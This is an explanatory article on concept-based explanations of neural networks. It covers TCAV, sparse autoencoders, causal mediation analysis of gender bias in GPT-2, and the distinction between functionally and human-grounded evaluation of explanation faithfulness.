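# Functional and human grounding of concept-based explanations of neural networks

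## How a neural network is explained through concepts

A concept explanation describes what a neural network does in terms of properties that people use themselves, such as stripes, gender or work experience. It belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, the branch of machine learning research that tries to make opaque models understandable. Most methods in that field score each piece of the raw input, such as a pixel of a photograph or a word of a sentence, by how much it contributed to the output. For a photograph, these scores form a heat map, or saliency map, which shows where the important pixels are but not what about them mattered. A bright patch on a zebra's flank is equally consistent with a network that responds to stripes and one that responds to the outline of a horse-like body.

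Researchers turned to concepts to supply the words that earlier explanations lacked, but they have not agreed on what a concept is. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed work from 2017 to mid-2023 and found the term used for attributes that people name in advance, clusters of similar examples, pieces of training images and phrases from written descriptions. All of these are higher-level than a pixel. Trust in a concept explanation depends on whether it reflects the network and whether people can understand and use it. Both require some way to connect the numbers inside a network to a word like "stripes".

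### Activations and directions

A neural network that classifies photographs by animal receives each photograph as a long list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. Each layer computes a new list from the one it receives, using coefficients fixed during training, and the last layer produces one score per class, such as zebra or horse. The numbers that a middle layer produces for a given photograph are called the layer's activations, and each position in that list is called a unit, or neuron.

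Splitting the network at a chosen layer gives two functions, applied one after the other. The first, h, turns the photograph x into activations h(x), and the second, g, turns those activations into a class score, so the photograph's zebra score is g(h(x)). *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) uses this split to bring several concept methods into one framework, and nearly everything below depends on the split.

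A single neuron usually doesn't stand for a single concept, such as stripes or savanna. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer. A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network encodes more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share them. The survey treats this as a hypothesis, since neurons with mixed meanings can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

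Most methods look for a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to a concept. If the layer has m units, its activations for a photograph x are a point h(x) in m-dimensional space, and a direction v is a list of m numbers specifying how much to raise or lower each unit. The dot product h(x) · v, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, measures how far the photograph's activations extend along v. If v is a good direction for stripes, the dot product is large for striped things and small for everything else. Adding a little of v to the activations should also change the output as more stripes would.

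The evidence that neural networks represent concepts as single directions in their activations is decent but mixed. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in the activations of many models, and adding a single direction to the activations often changes a model's behaviour as intended. But researchers have also found representations that curve or spread over several interacting subspaces, which no single direction describes well. Barez and colleagues conclude that linearity is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

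### Testing a concept that someone has in mind

A classifier that recognises zebras almost perfectly may rely on their stripes, or on a horse-like shape and a savanna background. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a way to test this in a trained network without retraining it.

1. An analyst collects photographs of striped things, which need not include any zebras, and a second set of random photographs.
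2. The network processes both sets, and the analyst records the activations at one layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its boundary is a flat surface through the activation space.
4. The direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector v.
5. For each zebra photograph, the analyst computes how the zebra score changes as the activations move a tiny step along v.
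6. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which that step raises the zebra score.

The quantity in step 5 is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇g(h(x)) · v

Here ∇g lists how fast the zebra score rises with each unit's activation. In a small example with invented numbers, the layer has two units, the stripes direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the savanna direction, learned in the same way from photographs of grassland, is (0.8, −0.6).

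| Zebra photograph | ∇g | S for stripes | S for savanna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.0, 1.0) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (1.0, −0.5) | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | (−1.0, 0.5) | −0.2 | −1.1 |
| 4 | (0.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 5 | (5.0, −3.0) | 0.6 | 5.8 |

For photograph 1, the stripes entry is 2.0 × 0.6 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 2.0. Four of the five stripes values are positive, so the TCAV score for stripes is 0.8. The score for savanna is 0.6. Stripes matter more by TCAV score, but savanna matters more by average sensitivity, which is 0.82 for stripes and 1.26 for savanna. TCAV uses only the signs of the values and ignores their sizes, though Kim and colleagues note that one could use the sizes instead. Concept importance, the measure of how much a concept contributes to an output, therefore depends on the formula as well as on the network.

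Another problem is that the procedure yields a vector for any set of photographs, even a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues guard against this by repeating the training, typically 500 times, against different batches of random photographs and keeping a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, a standard image classifier, this check removed a spurious high score for "dotted" on the zebra class. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was the most important concept. This is reassuring, but the competing concepts were other textures, such as dots and zigzags, so the result does not show whether the network relies on stripes or on savanna.

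A better test needs a network for which it is known in advance what the network relies on. The same paper used photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed on each image. Four networks were trained on versions of the data with different shares of wrong captions, so that each could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. Each network's accuracy on photographs without captions then roughly showed which it had used. The TCAV scores closely matched this measure. For cucumbers, the picture's score and the accuracy without captions both rose as the captions became less reliable. Fifty people who saw heat maps from such networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

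The experiment with three classes and a printed caption is an easy case, because the picture and the caption are easy to separate. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested harder cases. For one experiment, they generated images of coloured, textured shapes in which only triangles were ever red, and trained a network on classes that included "striped triangles". Redness is irrelevant to that class, and the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, whatever their colour, so it probably did not use red. TCAV still gave red a high score, because the directions for "red" and "triangle" overlapped. The same could happen with zebras. If stripes and savanna mostly appear together in the training photographs, their directions may overlap too, and a network that ignores the background could still receive a high savanna score.

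The score also depends on the layer at which it is computed. In a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Nicolson and colleagues could separate striped images from others with over 96% accuracy at every layer they tested. But while the score at a late layer indicated that stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard", the scores at earlier layers showed no evidence of any influence. They recommend computing the score at several layers and checking whether the directions of related concepts overlap before interpreting it.

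### Letting the concepts come out of the activations

TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought to specify. If the zebra classifier relies on the shape of the ears, but nobody collects photographs of ears, TCAV will not reveal this. A second family of methods starts from the activations and searches for directions that describe them compactly.

Fel and colleagues show that these methods solve versions of one problem. Each looks for a list of directions, called a dictionary, whose weighted sums approximately reproduce the network's activations for every photograph. The methods differ in how they constrain the weights and directions. Clustering allows only one direction per example, so it cannot describe an animal as both striped and horse-shaped. Principal component analysis picks the directions along which the examples vary most, so it may miss stripes if run only on zebra photographs,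 since every zebra has them. Non-negative matrix factorisation does not allow negative amounts, so it tends to describe examples as sums of parts.

The sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The idea goes back to work on sparse coding in neuroscience and signal processing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied it to the internal activations of language models such as the small Pythia-70M. Write a for the activations h(x). An encoder first computes a strength for each of n directions, where n is much larger than the number of units:

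z = ReLU(Wa + c)

W and c are learned coefficients, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

â = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The d's are the learned directions and b is a constant offset. For one zebra photograph the sum might come to b plus 3.1 times a direction for stripes, 1.7 times one for hoofed animals and 0.9 times one for dry grass, with every other strength at zero (these numbers are invented too). Training adjusts all the coefficients to minimise

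‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Training could lower the second term without changing the reconstruction by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate, so implementations usually fix each direction's length at one.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 directions at each layer of a Qwen3 language model with 1.7 billion parameters, with targets of 80 or 160 directions active at a time. The directions don't come with names, so a person or another language model has to look at the inputs that activate each one most strongly and work out what those inputs have in common.

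An analyst can then test how a direction affects the network's output by changing its strength. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, encode an image's activations, change one of the strengths, decode the result, and add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so that the edit is the only difference. The rest of the network then runs on the altered activations. For the zebra classifier, an analyst could set the strength of the stripes direction to zero and see how the zebra score changes. Stevens and colleagues found that altering directions for bird markings changed the predicted species in the expected way. This may not hold for every direction in the dictionary, and Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted directions may play no causal part in the model.

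Autoencoders can also have trouble separating stripes from savanna. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that reconstruction alone cannot separate two features that always occur together in the data. One direction for "striped animal on dry grass" reconstructs the activations just as well as two, with a smaller sparsity penalty. Separate directions can improve reconstruction only if the data include some zebras in zoos or some grassland without zebras.

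### Where the concepts come from, and when

TCAV is a supervised method because a person supplies the concepts, while sparse autoencoders discover concepts without being given them. Both explain a network after it has been trained. Other methods build concepts into the network from the start. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts a fixed list of named concepts, such as "striped" and "has hooves", and then computes its output from those predictions. The predicted values can carry extra information, so the output may depend on more than the named concepts.

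*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) covers all of these by defining a concept as any function that turns activations into a single number, the concept's strength.

| Method | Source of the concepts | When they enter | Strength of a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Examples that a person collects | After training | Dot product with v, plus a constant |
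| Sparse autoencoder | Discovered in the activations | After training | Dot product with a learned vector, plus a constant, with negative values set to zero |
| Concept bottleneck model | Concept labels that people supply | Built in | Value of one unit |
| Prototype network | Pieces of training images, found during training | Built in | Similarity between part of the input and a stored piece |

Supervised concepts have a known meaning, but someone has to collect examples of them, and those examples reflect any bias the collector has. Discovered concepts don't require collected examples and may include some that nobody would have thought to test, but people have to guess their meaning afterwards. Explaining a network after training doesn't change its accuracy, and it is the only option when the network already exists. Its main drawback, according to Poeta and colleagues, is that the network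 never had to learn these concepts, so nothing guarantees that it uses them.

### Three parts that can fail separately

Whatever the method, *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) divides a concept explanation into a set of concepts, the importance of each, and a way of showing or naming them to a person.

The set of concepts can be wrong even when the rest of the method works. An analyst who tests a zebra classifier for stripes and savanna but not body shape may get two accurate scores and still miss what the classifier mainly uses. A dictionary that merges stripes with dry grass has the same defect, which a better importance formula will not fix.

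Importance scores can be misleading even when the set of concepts is sensible. In the experiment with coloured shapes, the score for "red" was misleading even though "red", "striped" and "triangle" were the right concepts to ask about and anyone can understand them.

The remaining step is to show and name the concepts, and Poché and colleagues say there is no settled way to do this. One can list the words or display the images that activate a direction most, or ask a language model for a label. Stevens and colleagues give an example of how naming can go wrong. In CLIP, an image model trained with text, they found a direction that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. They then looked for a counterpart in DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, and found a direction that also responded to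 the Brazilian pictures. "Brazil" seemed the obvious name for it, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most were of lamps.

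## What it means for an explanation to be grounded

An explanation of a neural network can be easy to understand but wrong, such as the label "Brazil" for a direction that responds most strongly to photographs of lamps. It can also describe the network exactly, but in terms that nobody can follow. Researchers have terms to distinguish these failures, but one of the main ones, "functionally grounded", changed its meaning between 2017 and 2021 and can now mean different things in different papers.

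### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) introduced the terms "functionally grounded" and "human-grounded" in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain something in terms a person can understand. They complained that researchers mostly judged it by eye, and proposed sorting tests by how much they involve people.

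In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task. If a system explains its diagnoses to doctors, researchers measure whether doctors diagnose better with the explanations than without them. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that explanations written by people are an important baseline, since a machine's explanation may help, but less than a colleague's would.

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on simplified tasks, so that researchers can recruit laypeople. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call forward simulation. They might also say what change to the input would alter a given output.

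In functionally grounded evaluation, researchers compute a property of the explanation and use it as a proxy for quality, without testing the explanation on people. One such property is sparsity, or how few features the explanation mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this kind of evaluation is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy is a good one. Showing that one method produces shorter explanations than another means little unless experiments have also shown that people understand shorter explanations better.

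### How "functionally grounded" changed its meaning

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) adopted all three terms in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, their survey of methods for explaining language models after training. But they defined functionally grounded evaluation as a check on how well an explanation reflects the model, a property that most researchers call faithfulness. They kept roughly the old meaning of human-grounded evaluation, which tests whether an explanation is useful to people, for instance by letting them predict the model's behaviour on new data.

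Doshi-Velez and Kim use a functional test as a proxy for a test with people, so a good functional test should agree with what people can understand. Madsen and colleagues instead treat functional and human groundedness as two properties that often conflict, because more abstract explanations tend to be easier to understand but may reflect the model less. Their functional groundedness therefore cannot be a proxy for human understanding.

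An explanation can pass under one meaning and fail under the other. Suppose a zebra classifier relies on dry grass and the outline of the body and ignores stripes, but someone explains it with a short list of familiar concepts, "stripes" and "hooves". If earlier experiments have shown that people understand short lists best, this list passes a functional test in the 2017 sense and scores higher than an accurate list of five concepts. It fails in the 2021 sense because painting out the stripes doesn't change the zebra score, while replacing the grass with concrete lowers it sharply. A table of 16,000 directions with the exact contribution of each would pass in the 2021 sense because it reflects the network well, but fail in the 2017 sense because it is too long to be readable.

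Testing an explanation on people can fail to reveal that it is false. Suppose an explanation says that a classifier recognizes zebras by their stripes, when it actually relies on the grass behind them. Most photographs of zebras on grassland show both, so participants who believe the explanation will correctly predict that the classifier outputs "zebra". They will be wrong only on unusual photographs, such as one of a zebra in a concrete enclosure. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, argue that forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output, measures faithfulness as well as understanding, because people need an accurate explanation to predict accurately. This holds only if the test includes cases where the true explanation and its plausible rivals lead to different predictions.

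Both usages are still current. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) groups sparsity and faithfulness scores under "functionally-grounded metrics", because a computer can calculate both without human help. Pinto and Paquette also keep the original sense, and they conclude that functionally grounded tests make it hard to claim anything about faithfulness. Their conclusion is reasonable if the test counts concepts, but it would be a contradiction in the vocabulary of Madsen and colleagues, who define a functionally grounded test as a test of faithfulness.

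For concept explanations, the newer sense, faithfulness, matters more, since a short list of concepts is of little use if the network does not rely on them. Faithfulness is also harder to test than sparsity, which needs only a count. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects the model's logic, and points out that people have no access to that logic to check the explanation against it.

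### Plausibility and trust

Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as how convincing people find an explanation. Its example is a text generator that learns to justify a model's decisions by imitating explanations written by people. The output will sound like a person giving reasons, but they may not be the model's reasons. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when it has legal consequences. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem, because an explanation can persuade people even when it is unfaithful or the model is wrong.

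Human groundedness differs from plausibility because a person can understand an explanation without finding it convincing. The two are easy to confuse, since researchers have to ask people about both. For example, the explanation "This classifier recognises zebras by the grass" is clear, and anyone who accepts it can predict mistakes on photographs of empty grassland, but most people will find this a strange way to recognise a zebra.

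Pinto and Paquette make plausibility a precondition for understanding. This seems too strong, because they also say that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a problem with the model, and nobody could draw that conclusion from an explanation they did not understand. They argue more convincingly that asking people to choose the better of two explanations measures something close to plausibility. Doshi-Velez and Kim had listed that task among their human-grounded tests, so a test can be human-grounded and still show only which explanation people like. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend measuring whether explanations improve people's performance at a task instead of whether people find them plausible, satisfying or faithful.

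Trust is an attitude towards the system, not a property of the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, which people trust without any explanation of particular outputs. A good explanation may also reduce trust, and should if it reveals that a hiring model penalises women. Yet when Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 58.8% gave enhancing trust as a goal of their explanations, making it one of the two most common goals. If an experiment finds that users trust a model more after reading an explanation, this does not show that the explanation is true, or even that they understood it.

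### Gender bias inside GPT-2

Madsen and colleagues raised the problem of grounding concept explanations when discussing one study in particular, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). In that study, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues wanted to find the parts of GPT-2 that produce gender stereotypes. GPT-2 is a language model that predicts the next word of a text. After "The nurse said that", it gives "she" a much higher probability than "he".

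Causal mediation analysis comes from research on causes in medicine. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches, and the aspirin patients take for them may affect the disease too. The analysis separates the effect that passes through the aspirin from the drug's other effects on the disease. In GPT-2, a word in the sentence corresponds to the drug, and a component inside the network corresponds to the aspirin.

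For a sentence u, the outcome is the bias ratio:

y(u) = p(anti-stereotypical continuation | u) / p(stereotypical continuation | u)

A ratio below 1 means that the model favours the stereotype. In the paper's own example, GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% after "The nurse said that" and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Let u′ be the same sentence with "man" in place of "nurse". The probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio rises to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change:

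TE(u) = y(u′) / y(u) − 1

which here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. This is a concept effect measured on a whole input, and it says nothing yet about where in the network the effect arises. For that, Vig and colleagues run the model on the original sentence but give one component, z, the state that it has when the model processes the altered sentence. The natural indirect effect is the resulting change, averaged over all the sentences:

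NIE(z) = average of [ y(u, with z as in u′) / y(u) − 1 ]

The natural direct effect comes from the reverse swap, in which the sentence changes but the component keeps its old state. In the next table, the numbers are invented and the component is an attention head, a part of the network that brings information from earlier words to the position the model is processing.

| Sentence | Head's state comes from | p(he)/p(she) | Effect |
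|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | The nurse said that | 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 | none (starting point) |
| The nurse said that | The man said that | 0.30 | indirect: 0.30/0.25 − 1 = 0.2 |
| The man said that | The nurse said that | 11.5 | direct: 11.5/0.25 − 1 = 45 |
| The man said that | The man said that | 12 | total: 12/0.25 − 1 = 47 |

Copying this one head's state raises the ratio by 20%, a tiny part of the total effect. The direct and indirect effects do not quite add up to the total, and they do not have to in a non-linear network. Vig and colleagues found that the two effects nearly added up to the total for the most important heads in GPT-2 small.

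Vig and colleagues used different sentences for single neurons and attention heads, although Madsen and colleagues pair the "nurse" prompt with attention heads. For neurons, Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions, which gave 2,873 sentences like the "nurse" prompt. For attention heads, they used Winobias and Winogender, two collections of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. One begins "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits if "she" is the farmer. The altered sentence replaces "she" with "he", and the researchers copy the head's attention weights, which determine how much it draws from each earlier word.

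The total effects in five sizes of GPT-2, and in an untrained copy of the small one, were as follows.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, untrained | 117 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Distilled | 82 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 |
| Small | 117 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 |
| Medium | 345 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 |
| Large | 774 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 |
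| Extra-large | 1,558 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 |

The untrained network shows almost no effect, so training must produce it. On the sentences with ambiguous pronouns, larger models mostly show larger effects. On the professions, size matters less, although the effect jumps in the largest model.

In GPT-2 small, changing ten of the 144 attention heads moved the bias ratio as much as changing all of them. The first six heads the selection procedure picked were all in layers 4 and 5, in the middle of the network. Changing about 4% of the neurons likewise had as much effect as changing all of them. Many of the other heads and neurons reduce the effect, partly cancelling the contributions of those that increase it, so a well-chosen few can have as much effect as the whole set.

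### What a measured effect leaves open

Madsen and colleagues judged that this study measured neither functional nor human groundedness. They added that it was not obvious how to measure functional groundedness, and that many other kinds of explanation also lack an established measure.

The study's main result for attention is a heat map with one square per head, but the researchers did not test what people could do with it. One test of human grounding would be to have participants study the map and then predict which pronoun GPT-2 will prefer after "The plumber said that". They would probably do badly, because the map shows where an effect occurs but not which professions cause it.

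Functional grounding is more puzzling, because the explanation is itself a measurement of the model. A TCAV score is based on a tiny step along a learned direction, so one can compare it with what happens when the stripes actually change. For an indirect effect, the researchers have already made the change and recorded the result. Vig and colleagues point out that they can run the same sentence through a trained model under any intervention, whereas medical researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

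What the measured effect means depends on which intervention the researcher chooses. Vig and colleagues say that an unbiased model would have a ratio of 1 for "nurse". Such a model could still associate "man" with "he" and give a ratio of 13.1 for "man". Its total effect would then be 13.1/1 − 1 = 12.1, not zero. The measure therefore mixes the stereotype about nurses with the ordinary meaning of "man", and a head that only matches pronouns to gendered nouns would have an indirect effect even in the unbiased model. Comparing the model with an untrained network cannot separate the two, because an untrained network has learned neither the stereotype nor the meaning.

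Using different sentences can also change which heads appear important. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, computed the indirect effects of attention heads in GPT-2 small on sentences about professions, as in the invented example. The most important heads were mostly in the final layers, not the middle ones. Chintam and colleagues suspect that the choice of dataset explains the difference, but the procedures also differed, since they copied each head's output rather than its attention weights. In either case, the description "the heads responsible for gender bias in GPT-2 small" is incomplete without the sentences and the swap. The result can also depend on how the continuations are scored. When Vig and colleagues repeated their analysis on BERT, a model that fills in missing words, the effect looked concentrated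 under one scoring method and spread out under another.

The altered network may also be in a state that no sentence would produce. One head behaves as if the sentence were about a man, while the rest of the network still processes a sentence about a nurse. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. In a layer with two units, the activations on real inputs might always lie within a distance r of some centre. Measured from that centre, one input might give (r, 0) and another (0, r). Copying the first unit's value from the first input into the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the natural range.

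Grant and colleagues found similar departures with three common methods of intervention, including editing through sparse autoencoders. A departure does not undermine a claim about the output if it has no effect on what the later layers compute. It can mislead if it activates a pathway that real inputs never use, because the output may then change as the researcher expected but for the wrong reason. They demonstrate the misleading kind in small artificial networks, which shows that it is possible but not how common it is in models like GPT-2.

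People usually also want an explanation to hold beyond the sentences that produced it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether the state of an attention head can carry a computation from one prompt to another. In the language model Qwen, removing five heads damaged the answers to arithmetic with clock times. Restoring the state of the most important head at the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, which suggested that the head might hold the requested operation. But copying its state into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21 when the state came from an addition prompt and by 1.34 when it came from another subtraction prompt, so the copied state carried general features of the prompt, not addition. Quirke ran the full test on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, none of them about gender,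 and does not claim that transferable states are absent elsewhere.

To reduce gender bias, Chintam and colleagues retrained only the ten heads with the largest indirect effects on sentences about professions, using text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. Stereotyping fell by 3.5% on CrowS-Pairs, a broad test of bias. On Winobias it fell by 1.4%, which was not statistically significant and no better than the 1.9% from retraining ten random heads. Choosing heads this way therefore helped reduce one form of gender bias but not another.

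Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, found a similar gap in a model that answers questions about photographs. They measured how much replacing each layer's activations shifted the model's answers about gender and occupation, then tried to reduce the bias by intervening at six of the layers. The size of a layer's effect correlated only weakly with how much intervening there reduced the bias (r = 0.33). Six layers are too few to make that figure reliable, but intervening at the layer with the second-largest effect barely reduced the bias, which is a problem for anyone using these effects to choose where to intervene.

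The most ambitious step is to go from showing that a head affects the pronoun to claiming that it represents gender. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, studied language models tuned to translate from English into languages such as Italian, where the article before a profession shows the person's gender. They selected the heads that paid most attention to "he" or "she" in the English sentence and switched off up to 20 of them. The models then had trouble producing feminine forms, but masculine forms were largely unaffected. When the English sentence gave no clue about gender, one of the models chose masculine forms about 90% of the time. Manna and colleagues suggest that the models assume a man by default and that these heads help override the assumption when the sentence contains "she". Calling such a component a "gender head"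 would be misleading, even if every measurement of its effect were correct.

The concept examined in the GPT-2 study is also open to interpretation. Madsen and colleagues describe it as occupation, whereas Vig and colleagues set out to study gender. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes both, so we cannot use any indirect effect computed from that swap to determine which description is right.

A defender of the method can accept all of this and reply that the measurement needs no further proof within its stated scope. The experiment measured how much, on average, replacing this head's attention weights changes this ratio in GPT-2 small on these sentences, and the result is correct unless there was a programming error. This reply seems right. It also shows why it is odd to ask how functionally grounded an indirect effect is, as though the number were an estimate of some further quantity. The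 objections about artificial states, other prompts and the name "gender" apply to broader claims that people are tempted to base on the number.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines the faithfulness of importance scores relative to a particular model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. The scores must predict the observed effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and edits to concepts must stay within the range of activations that real inputs produce. An indirect effect automatically meets the prediction requirement for the swap and sentences used to measure it, but for any other intervention it is a prediction that can fail.

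Vig and colleagues had already published the figures for one such test, though they did not present it as a test of faithfulness. The test treats the indirect effects of single components as importance scores and uses their sum to predict the effect of changing all the components at once. This works well for attention heads, where the sum is within 11.3% of the measured effect. For the neurons of GPT-2 small, the separate effects add up to 4.0, but changing all the neurons together has an effect of 112.3.

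## Faithfulness as recovering the model's output

Adding up the separate indirect effects in GPT-2 was a simple attempt to infer a model's behaviour from an explanation. Many measures of functional groundedness for concept explanations likewise count an explanation as faithful if someone could recover the model's output from it alone.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, give this idea a general formula:

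error(E) = average over inputs x of d( f(x), s(E(x)) )

Here f(x) is the model's output, E(x) is the explanation for that input, and s is a surrogate, a simple function that predicts the output from the explanation alone. d is the distance between the two outputs, so an error of zero means perfect faithfulness. For a zebra photograph, E(x) might list how much of "stripes" and "hooves" the photograph contains and how important each is to the zebra score. The surrogate might multiply each amount by its importance and add the results. If the network's score is 10 and the surrogate's is 8, the photograph adds 2 to the total error before averaging.

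The formula does not specify which surrogate or distance to use. Almost every method for discovering concepts came with its own test, and Kumar and Ahuja found that nobody had compared the tests.

### Deleting the important concepts

Many researchers use no surrogate and instead remove the concepts that the explanation ranks highest, then measure how much the model's performance drops. They treat a steep drop as evidence that the explanation is faithful. An insertion test does the reverse, starting from a blank input and adding the top concepts one by one.

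ACE, a method from 2019, cuts photographs into segments and groups segments with similar activations into concepts. Its deletion test paints a concept's segments grey and records how often the network still classifies the photographs correctly. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) deletes concepts from the activations instead of the pixels. It finds the concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation. To delete one, it sets that concept's amount to zero, adds up the other concepts, runs the rest of the network on the sum and records the class score.

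Fel and colleagues used this test to compare two ways of ranking concepts, TCAV and the Sobol index. To compute Sobol indices, they scaled all the concept amounts by random factors between 0 and 1. A concept's index is the share of the resulting variation in the output that depends on that concept, including its interactions with others. On more than 100,000 images, the class score fell faster when they deleted concepts in order of Sobol index than in order of TCAV score. This is some evidence for the Sobol ranking, but the test favours it because a Sobol index already measures what happens to the output when concepts shrink towards zero.

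Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, turn the drop into a single number. With r concepts, and with Aₖ as the accuracy after removing the top k,

deletion score = [ (A₀ − A₁) + (A₀ − A₂) + … + (A₀ − Aᵣ) ] / (r + 1)

Suppose a zebra explanation has three concepts, and that removing stripes, then body shape, then grass reduces the model's accuracy from 100% to 60%, 20% and 0%. The score is (0.4 + 0.8 + 1.0)/4 = 0.55. An explanation with the same concepts in the opposite order might give 95%, 60% and 0%, for a score of 0.36. The test can therefore detect a bad ranking, but not wrong importance values. It uses the importances only to order the concepts, so multiplying the importance of stripes by 100 would leave the score at 0.55.

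### Two objections to deletion

Kumar and Ahuja first object that there is no neutral way to remove a concept. Painting a zebra's flank grey hides the stripes but leaves a grey patch in the shape of a flank, which may also affect the score. Setting the amount of "stripes" to zero has a similar problem, because if the directions for "stripes" and "dry grass" overlap, some of the stripes remain in "dry grass". Averaging over the values that the missing feature could plausibly have taken is more accurate but takes a lot of computation.

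They also object that deletion produces inputs or activations unlike any the network met in training, and its behaviour on these may have little to do with its normal behaviour. Grant and colleagues raised the same worry about causal interventions. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack that exploits this difference by changing how a model behaves on unnatural inputs, so that the explanation hides features the model relies on for natural ones.

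Strange activations are much less of a worry at the last layer, where a class score is usually a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Removing a concept's contribution from a sum lowers the total by exactly that contribution, however odd the remaining activation is. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if the activations are also a weighted sum of the concept amounts, then adding a concept to a blank, removing it from the whole and multiplying its amount by the gradient all give the same contribution. Kumar and Ahuja leave all deletion tests out of their comparison, which seems right for grey patches but too strict for deleting concepts at the last layer.

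### Why FACE still uses deletion

Bhusal and colleagues use deletion and insertion, two tests borrowed from research on heat maps. They want a test based on the network's own performance because people's intuitions are a poor guide to what a network relies on. That is a good reason not to judge explanations by eye, but using a surrogate would also avoid this.

Methods such as CRAFT choose concepts that rebuild the activations closely, but the rebuilt activations can still change the prediction. FACE adds a penalty for any difference between the network's class probabilities on the original and rebuilt activations, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is zero when the probabilities are identical. The table gives results for 10,000 correctly classified photographs from ten ImageNet classes. ICE is another method based on matrix factorisation.

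| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (higher is better) | Error in rebuilt activations | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.691 | 0.510 | – | – |
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.296 | 0.359 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.451 | 0.240 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.497 | 0.220 |

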